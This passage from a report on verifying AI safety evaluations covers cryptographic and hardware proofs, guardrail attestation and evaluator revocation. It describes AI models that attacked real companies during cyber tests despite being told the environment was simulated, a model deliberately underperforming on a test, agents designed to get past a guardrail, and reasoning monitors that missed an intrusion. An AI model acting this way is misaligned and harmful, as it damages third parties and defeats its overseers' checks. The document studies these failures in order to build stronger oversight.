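South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that produces such proofs for many kinds of model. A developer can bundle the proofs for a whole test so that anyone can calculate the score, or add a further proof that reveals only the score. The proofs take a long time to produce. For their small language model, nanoGPT, which had 250,000 parameters, a single proof involved 9.4 million constraints and took 46 minutes. Each token the model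 writes needs a new proof.

Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system on 32 processor threads. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the best speeds, but its proofs show that a developer carried out a training step, not an evaluation.

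| Source | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Image classifier, 19,800 parameters | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens of text | 526 seconds | Not included |
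| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters, training on 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

At 388 seconds per proof, 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about 54 hours on the 7-billion-parameter model, which might be acceptable. Long answers would take much longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. Developers rarely disclose the size of their best closed models, but the open model that Asad and Grunseid served is about 18 times the size of that 13-billion-parameter model. Proving A's whole cyber test is therefore not feasible for now.

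Another method needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI* has the developer commit to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree, the structure that public logs use, and then reveal the values along one path through the model. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But a single check can miss an error elsewhere, and the developer has to reveal the weights along the path, so the method provides less certainty and secrecy than a full proof.

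### What valid evidence leaves open

With hardware evidence, H's record for D's next model, N, could show that a known program ran a model with a specific digest on a test with a specific digest and produced the recorded score. The processor would compute the model's digest, so A would no longer have to write "as supplied by D". The evidence would also prevent honest mistakes such as mixing up two results.

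Proof that a test was run doesn't show that the test measures the danger. An evaluator that dropped 40 password tasks to help D would still get a valid hardware report on the other 80. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A proof also wouldn't reveal that N had recognised the test and deliberately done badly, because N really would have got the low score. Encrypting the questions does, however, stop D from training N on them beforehand.

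A developer could also repeat a test until it gets a lucky score. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the same 4-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on general knowledge across three set-ups, mostly because its answers involve randomness. H should require a log entry at the start of each run, so that the developer can't discard low-scoring runs unnoticed.

H can compare the digest in the report with the files it will serve. A buyer who reaches N only over the internet can't make that comparison, so the last stage of Attestable Audits puts the served model in a secure environment too. The environment won't start if the model's digest differs from the tested one, and each answer comes with a signed report linking it to the audit. With zero-knowledge proofs, the buyer could instead ask D to prove that a random selection of past answers came from the tested model. If D had used a different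 model for 5% of answers, checking 60 random answers would reveal the substitution about 95% of the time.

The chip itself may be insecure. Schnabl and colleagues list known attacks that observe a processor's side effects, interrupt it at chosen moments or tamper with how it locates data in memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unprotected, while the newer B100 encrypts both. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, which is a serious gap if D keeps N on its own premises. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, academic researchers used a device attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that Intel machines use to sign hardware attestations. Anyone with such a key could forge a report for a test that never ran.

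H should therefore ask for the test to run in a data centre that D doesn't control, and reject reports from chips with known, unrepaired flaws. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the run on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But a flaw in any one of these chips could leak the model or the questions.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

A guardrail is software that screens an AI system's requests, actions or replies. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to confirm that an agent's developer ran the guardrail it advertises. The developer loads a public guardrail into a secure environment and then adds its private agent. Each reply can come with a signed report showing that the guardrail processed it.

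The researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. Replies took about a third longer. The secure machine cost $0.19 an hour, compared with about $0.01 for a typical ordinary machine that could run the agent.

In a test by Jin and colleagues, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material. A developer could show a valid proof for every reply while the guardrail let almost half of the unsafe ones through. A malicious developer could get even more through by studying the public code and designing an agent to get past the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

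Their prototype also sends requests to AI models on other companies' servers. The secure environment shows which service the program contacted, but not which model answered. An evaluator that uses a rented AI model to grade answers would likewise be unable to show which model did the grading, even if the rest of its test ran on secure hardware.

### Work that no fixed program can do

Both kinds of evidence cover a program that somebody can write before the test begins. A skilled tester instead reads N's reply, notices an odd phrase and tries something unplanned. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes many methods that examine a model's internals or train it further. One of them, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation of how the model works inside, but a researcher has to think of the explanation first.

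Interviews and reviews of company practice are even less like a program run. Suppose an employee tells an evaluator that managers ignored a warning about N. A signed recording would show what the employee said, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether it was true, perhaps by reading old emails and talking to the managers. Being recorded might also scare the employee into silence. A hardware report can't show whether D's staff follow the company's safety rules when a launch is late.

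Secure hardware can still make the testers' records more reliable. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested whole conversations of 50 prompts, and the attestation added 17 to 29 seconds to sessions lasting roughly four to eight minutes. If N writes working attack code in such a session, D can't easily claim that the evaluator invented the transcript. A session without attack code is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that those prompts failed.

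### Choosing the evidence

An independent repeat is the best check on a test's design, because a second team can choose different tasks and notice what the first team overlooked. However, it takes as many resources as another test, and it won't expose the deception if D gives both teams the same overcautious model. Hardware evidence can address that deception but can't make up for a badly designed test, so H should ask for both hardware evidence and an independent repeat for the most dangerous capabilities.

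For N, H asks D to run the fixed cyber tasks on confidential GPUs in an outside data centre. H still accepts signatures alone for the open-ended cyber work and the biologists' judgements, and requires results from two evaluators in each area.

| Situation | What to ask for | What the gate operator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk use, and a competent evaluator with no stake in the result | Signature alone | The evaluator's honesty and care |
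| Open-ended probing, interviews or a review of company practice | Signature, with attested transcripts where possible | The evaluator's skill and judgement |
| Fixed test of a closed model, run by the developer or through its interface | Hardware evidence | The chip, the test's design and whoever reviewed the code |
| Model reached only over the internet | Hardware evidence for the test and for the served model | The same, plus any outside services the model uses |
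| Small model or filter with secret weights, where the parties don't trust a chip maker | Zero-knowledge proof | The proof software and the test's design |
| Open model and a cheap test | Independent repeat by the gate operator | Its own competence and the test's design |
| Severe possible harm, a surprising pass or doubts about the original test | Independent repeat by a different evaluator, with hardware evidence if the model is closed | That both teams haven't missed the same danger |

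## Responding to compromised evaluators and withdrawing recognition

Host H examined evaluators A, B and C before it recognised them, but any of them can become less trustworthy afterwards. If a thief copies an evaluator's signing key, H can't be sure who signed a result. If an evaluator discovers that it set up its tests wrongly, H knows who signed the results but can't be sure they are right. If a developer buys the evaluator, its past findings may still be sound, but its future ones are suspect.

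| Event | Warning signs | First actions | Test for restoring trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Log entries the evaluator doesn't recognise, or a sudden request to change keys | Suspend the key, establish when the theft happened, sort results by timestamp | New key with full enrolment, and an outside check that the intruder has gone |
| Breach or serious error in the evaluator's systems | Unexpected network traffic, unexplained jumps in scores, complaints from other clients | Stop the affected tests, save the records, list every result that used the faulty set-up | Repeats of a sample of affected tests, and a trial showing that the evaluator would notice a recurrence |
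| Loss of competence or independence | Departure of key staff, missed flaws, a new owner, a large contract with a developer | Pause new work, ask for an explanation, set a date for a decision | A new proficiency test, or the end of the tie |

Suspension means that H's software stops counting a key or result while people investigate. Revocation is a published notice that nobody should rely on the key or result any longer. H can suspend on fairly weak evidence because a false alarm only causes some delay, but H should have good evidence before it revokes.

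An intruder who stole the signing key may also have altered test records, so H should treat a key theft as a possible breach until the evaluator shows otherwise.

### DigiNotar

*Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011), a summary of the security firm Fox-IT's first findings, reports that an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar around 17 June 2011, and that the company noticed two days later but apparently did nothing. SecurityWeek reports that one weak password opened all the servers, the public web servers ran outdated software, and DigiNotar kept no secure central record of network activity.

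The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that 531 were detected and that the intruder controlled every certificate server, including one for Dutch government services. Attackers used a false certificate for Google to send people in Iran to fake Google sites that their browsers accepted as genuine. The attack affected 298,140 internet addresses.

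DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, which ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* lists first among the issues. An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack after Chrome displayed a warning. Chrome had its own list of the keys to expect for Google's sites, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. The false certificate became public on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked it that evening, according to the *Operation Black Tulip Report* (2011). By then, 50 days had passed since the first false certificate and 71 since DigiNotar noticed the break-in.

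Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar altogether. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first exempted the certificates used by the Dutch government, then ended the exemption when the government lost confidence in them. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

Revoking DigiNotar's 531 known fraudulent certificates would not have been enough, because the intruder had controlled the servers that recorded what the company issued, and nobody could be sure there were no others. If an evaluator were compromised in the same way, nobody could trust any of its signed results, even the genuine ones, unless an independent record showed which of them came before the break-in.

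### Noticing a stolen key

Evaluators have already had keys stolen, though apparently not signing keys. In March 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys, which give access to a developer's models (METR, 2026). A METR researcher had put the key on a personal server, where a fault in an app silently turned off the login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server to reveal the key, then used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks.

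METR missed the theft because its own tests also use enormous amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. The developer had given METR free access, so it received no bill and had no spending limit. After discovering the theft, METR cut off the researcher's access, preserved a copy of the server, replaced the credentials and told the developer. An outside consultant checked its findings. METR found no sign that the attacker had reached anything else, and it has since added alerts for unusual use.

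Misuse of a signing key should be easier to spot in the public log, but somebody has to read the alerts.

### A key theft at B

On 25 October 2027, while moving to a new hardware module, B leaves an encrypted backup of its signing key on a file server, with the password in the same folder. An intruder copies both on 1 November and uses the key to sign two favourable results. Each time, B's log monitor alerts an employee who is on leave. She returns on 22 November, 21 days after the theft, and phones H.

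H calls back on the number it has on file and suspends the key within the hour. B then publishes a revocation signed with the stolen key. H can safely accept this revocation because only somebody with the key could have signed it, and if that person were the thief, H would have to stop trusting the key anyway.

The key has signed 40 results. Independent timestamps show that 34 of them existed before 1 November, so the thief can't have forged them and they remain valid. H suspends the 6 results logged after the theft.

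| Results | Number | What B's records show | H's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged before the theft | 34 | No need to check | Stand |
| Logged after the theft | 4 | B ran the tests and two signers approved the text | Suspend, then restore |
| Logged after the theft | 2 | No test took place | Suspend, then reject permanently |

This sorting depends on the date of the theft. B's server records show that someone copied the backup on 1 November. Without those records, H would have to use the earliest possible date, 25 October, and suspend any results from the week in between. B also checks the six results against copies of its test records stored elsewhere, because the intruder could have altered the ones on the file server.

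H has admitted 12 models. Nine still meet the quorum without the suspended results. The other three, P, Q and R, went into service in November, and each is now one pass short in one risk area. H can leave a model running, restrict it, move its customers to another model or switch it off, and can order a replacement test at the same time.

If one in ten models is unsafe and each evaluator independently gets 10% of models wrong, as in the earlier example, a model with two passes has a 1 in 730 chance of being unsafe, compared with 1 in 82 with one pass. The suspension therefore makes the known risk about nine times as high. That may be tolerable for a few days if switching the model off would hurt people, but it may be hard to justify if customers have an alternative.

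| Model | Suspended result | Main use | H's choice during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Biology | Summarising patient records at a hospital | Two managers approve a seven-day exception for the hospital only |
| Q | Biology | A public chatbot | Move customers to an older approved model |
| R | Cyber | Agents that log in to customers' computers | Switch it off and ask C to test it |

By 26 November, B has confirmed the results for P and Q and signed them again with a new key, so both models meet the quorum. The result for R is one of the two forgeries. H should treat this as worse than a missing result, because whoever forged a pass may have expected R to fail a real test. But the forger might not be R's developer, and H shouldn't accuse anyone before investigating. R stays off until C has tested it.

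B has to repeat the whole enrolment for its new key, because the thief could also use the old key to approve a new one. An outside security firm confirms that the intruder no longer has access, and B arranges for log alerts to reach two people, with a test alert every month.

### The errors at Irregular

In 2026, some test environments at Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluator, were connected to the internet even though they were meant to be closed, but nobody forged its results.

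After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

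In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7's simulated target had an invented name that matched a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

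Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI two days later that one of its models had also exploited a real website. Meta and Google had incidents too. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed all four developers in late July, but that the public learned of the incidents in stages, with Google's last. Willison (2026) notes that Google had not thought the intrusions warranted disclosure because its model did no harm and stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

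#### What the incidents say about Irregular's results

They show that Irregular's description of its own test conditions could be wrong. If Irregular had signed a result that listed "no internet" as a condition, it would have done so honestly, but the claim would have been false. Anthropic shares the blame because, by its own account, the two companies misunderstood each other and neither had checked every route to the internet.

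An open internet connection can raise or lower a model's score. The model might find useful tools or leaked passwords online and seem more capable than it would in a closed network. It might also waste hours on the wrong company and fail a task it could have completed. Underestimating capability is the more dangerous error at a safety gate because it can let through a model that should have been stopped.

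The incidents don't show that most of Irregular's scores are wrong. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and the six runs in Anthropic's first review come to about 1 in 23,500. Removing so few runs would barely change an average score. But these figures count only the runs in which a model attacked somebody. To judge the scores, a gate operator also needs the number of runs with an open connection, which Irregular's account doesn't give.

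It is also unclear how far the fault extended. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The companies may mean different things by "scenario". Until they explain the discrepancy, a gate operator shouldn't limit its suspension to one scenario.

The slow discovery is also worrying. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, so the problem had existed for about six months before anyone noticed. Irregular rightly argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a cyberattack test are full of attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute did better in a test that began on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, although it didn't tell OpenAI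 until 3 August.

#### How a gate operator should respond

A host that relied on Irregular would first need to know which results came from a faulty set-up. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that buyers ask evaluators whether they can trace which results were affected months later. If Irregular can, the host suspends only those results. Otherwise, the host has to suspend every result from the same family of tests.

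The host would also need prompt notice. Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' public comments. When Martin asked in August whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson declined to go into details (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Critics quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* objected that the later report still gave no total. Loyalty to clients is understandable, but it could leave hosts and buyers who aren't clients relying on doubtful results for weeks. H should make recognition conditional on confidential notice within two working days, whatever the client prefers.

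Early explanations of an incident can change. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It has engaged METR to investigate independently for at least eight weeks. H should wait for a similar independent review before fully restoring an evaluator.

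In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure, and says the company fixed the fault the same day. But Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, so the time pressure remains. Before reinstating Irregular, a host could ask an outside tester to open one unannounced connection and check whether the alarm goes off within an hour. The alarm should depend on network traffic rather than on the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

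*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) likewise advises organisations to verify containment before they resume work with AI agents. The guidance is voluntary, so H would have to write the requirement into its own terms.

Irregular's later work gives some reason for confidence in its skill. It tested how well the open model GLM-5.3 could find planted flaws in public code, and reported that code remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A careless evaluator might have credited those successes entirely to the model's skill. A host could reasonably go back to recognising Irregular's analysis of models before it trusts the company to contain them.

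### Planned withdrawal: Symantec and Entrust

When an evaluator has become unreliable but nobody is exploiting the weakness, the gate operator has time to plan how to withdraw recognition. Web browsers have planned the withdrawal of trust from certificate authorities much larger than DigiNotar.

In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list drew attention to certificates that Symantec had issued improperly. Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, reproduces Google's account of what followed. As Google asked more questions, the number of bad certificates rose from an initial 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four other organisations cause certificates to be issued, and had not supervised them enough.

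Google couldn't remove Symantec all at once because Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks in Firefox, and a sudden removal would have broken many websites. Google also feared that users who saw constant warnings would learn to ignore them. In March it proposed a gradual withdrawal, which it debated in public before settling the dates in July. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out the phases.

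| Chrome version | Public release | Symantec certificates it stopped accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | March 2018 | Issued after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 | April 2018 | Issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 70 | October 2018 | All remaining ones from the old system |

Chrome rejected the oldest certificates before those from the middle period because Symantec had been required to log every certificate publicly since June 2016, which let outsiders check the later ones for mistakes. Chrome 70 applied the last phase to a small share of users first, then to everyone over several weeks. Google (2018) also let businesses postpone the change until 1 January 2019. This caution left Chrome users relying on the oldest certificates for more than four months longer than under a proposal by Mozilla's Gervase Markham, which would have rejected them in December 2017.

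Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, published on 27 June 2024, announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November. Certificates with a log timestamp up to 11 November would still work until they expired. The timestamps came from the logs, so Entrust couldn't backdate a certificate to avoid the cut-off. DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates* gives slightly later cut-off dates for Apple and Mozilla.

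In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust replied that it had misinterpreted the rules and that its attempt to fix the problem had created further errors unrelated to security. One such mistake would hardly justify removal, but Google had the better argument because it pointed to six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve.

### Test laboratories and the FCC

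The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on recognised laboratories to test phones and other radio equipment. In May 2025, it adopted rules against recognising laboratories that certain foreign governments or companies own or control. In September, it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said belonged to or answered to the Chinese government. The laboratories had a chance to respond.

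The FCC did not have to show that any of the laboratories had falsified a test. This is a sensible way to handle a loss of independence, since biased judgement is hard to prove from one report. But it can be unfair to a laboratory that does honest work, so the list keeper should define the forbidden ties in advance and apply the same definition to everyone.

### Setting the terms of withdrawal

H should write to the evaluator with its evidence and allow 30 days for a reply. If the danger is immediate, H can suspend the evaluator during that time. The evaluator should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision, as ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, requires. An appeal shouldn't automatically lift a suspension, or an incompetent evaluator could keep passing models for months by appealing.

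The right cut-off date depends on what went wrong.

| Reason for withdrawal | Cut-off date | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| A developer bought the evaluator | The start of takeover talks, if known | Stand |
| The specialists left | The day they left | Stand |
| Its skill declined gradually | The last proficiency test it passed | Stand, with repeat tests for the most dangerous capabilities |
| It falsified a result | None | H suspends all of them |

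Google acknowledged that site owners could delay the effect of Entrust's removal by buying a new certificate just before the deadline. Developers might likewise seek a final pass from an evaluator that is about to lose recognition. H can prevent this by accepting results from the notice period only if the parties logged the commission before H gave notice.

H needs little transition time for old results because none counts towards a new approval after 90 days. Models already in service are harder to handle. H should recheck them if the reason for withdrawal casts doubt on the earlier results, starting with those that could do the most harm. It could allow, say, 60 days for replacement tests, but shorten this if new evidence suggests that a model is dangerous. Google similarly reserved the right to bring its Symantec dates forward.

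An evaluator that wants to regain recognition should apply as a newcomer would, with a new admission file and a new proficiency test. H could make its recognition provisional for the first six months.

### Evaluators too widely used to remove

After B's key was stolen, H couldn't approve any new model until B had enrolled a new key, because H's biology quorum needs both B and C. If B had deserved permanent removal, H would have had to stop admitting models, lower the quorum or overlook B's faults. A host that earns money from new models would probably be tempted to overlook the faults.

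To catch this problem before it becomes urgent, H should calculate every month how many models would fall below the quorum without each evaluator's results. If losing one evaluator would affect more than a few models, H needs another evaluator in that area. Helping A prepare for its second biology test is much less disruptive than closing the gate.

Supervision is another option. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes a plan in which an independent company was to issue certificates while Symantec rebuilt its own systems. Symantec chose DigiCert for this, then decided to sell it the whole certificate business. H could similarly let B continue biology tests for a few months with C's staff checking every run. H would still have two signatures, but they would be less independent of each other, so it should use this arrangement only until it finds another evaluator.

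### Removal for an unwelcome finding

The power to remove dishonest evaluators can also be used against honest ones. H may resent an evaluator that fails a popular model. A government may want to protect a national developer, which is a risk in California's proposal for revoking evaluators' licences. They would seldom give the finding as the official reason, since almost any evaluator has missed a deadline or made a minor error that could serve as a pretext.

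Google had a possible conflict of interest in the Symantec case, as it had launched its own certificate authority in January 2017. But it published its evidence, let Symantec and others challenge it, and changed its plan after the debate. Mozilla also reached its own decision to remove Symantec's old certificates. A gate operator can copy the public reasons and the outside check:

- It publishes the grounds for removal before any dispute arises.
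- People with no sales targets decide, and the published decision includes the evaluator's reply.
- An outside panel reviews any removal within six months of a failing result from that evaluator.
- The evaluator remains free to publish its findings.

H can also remove most of the incentive. If it suspends or removes an evaluator, it should stop counting that evaluator's passes but leave every failure in force until somebody resolves it. A bad evaluator could abuse this rule by failing a model just before being removed and claiming persecution, so another evaluator should promptly repeat the failed tasks. H would ignore a failure only if it proved to be forged or the repeat showed it was wrong.

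In January 2028, C finds that a popular new model can help a moderately skilled user break into a hospital network. H's sales director proposes removing C from the list because two of its reports in 2027 were overdue. H's published grounds for removal include late reports, but only after a written warning, which C never received. Even if H removed C, the model would stay on hold until A or B had repeated the tasks. H asks A to begin on Monday.
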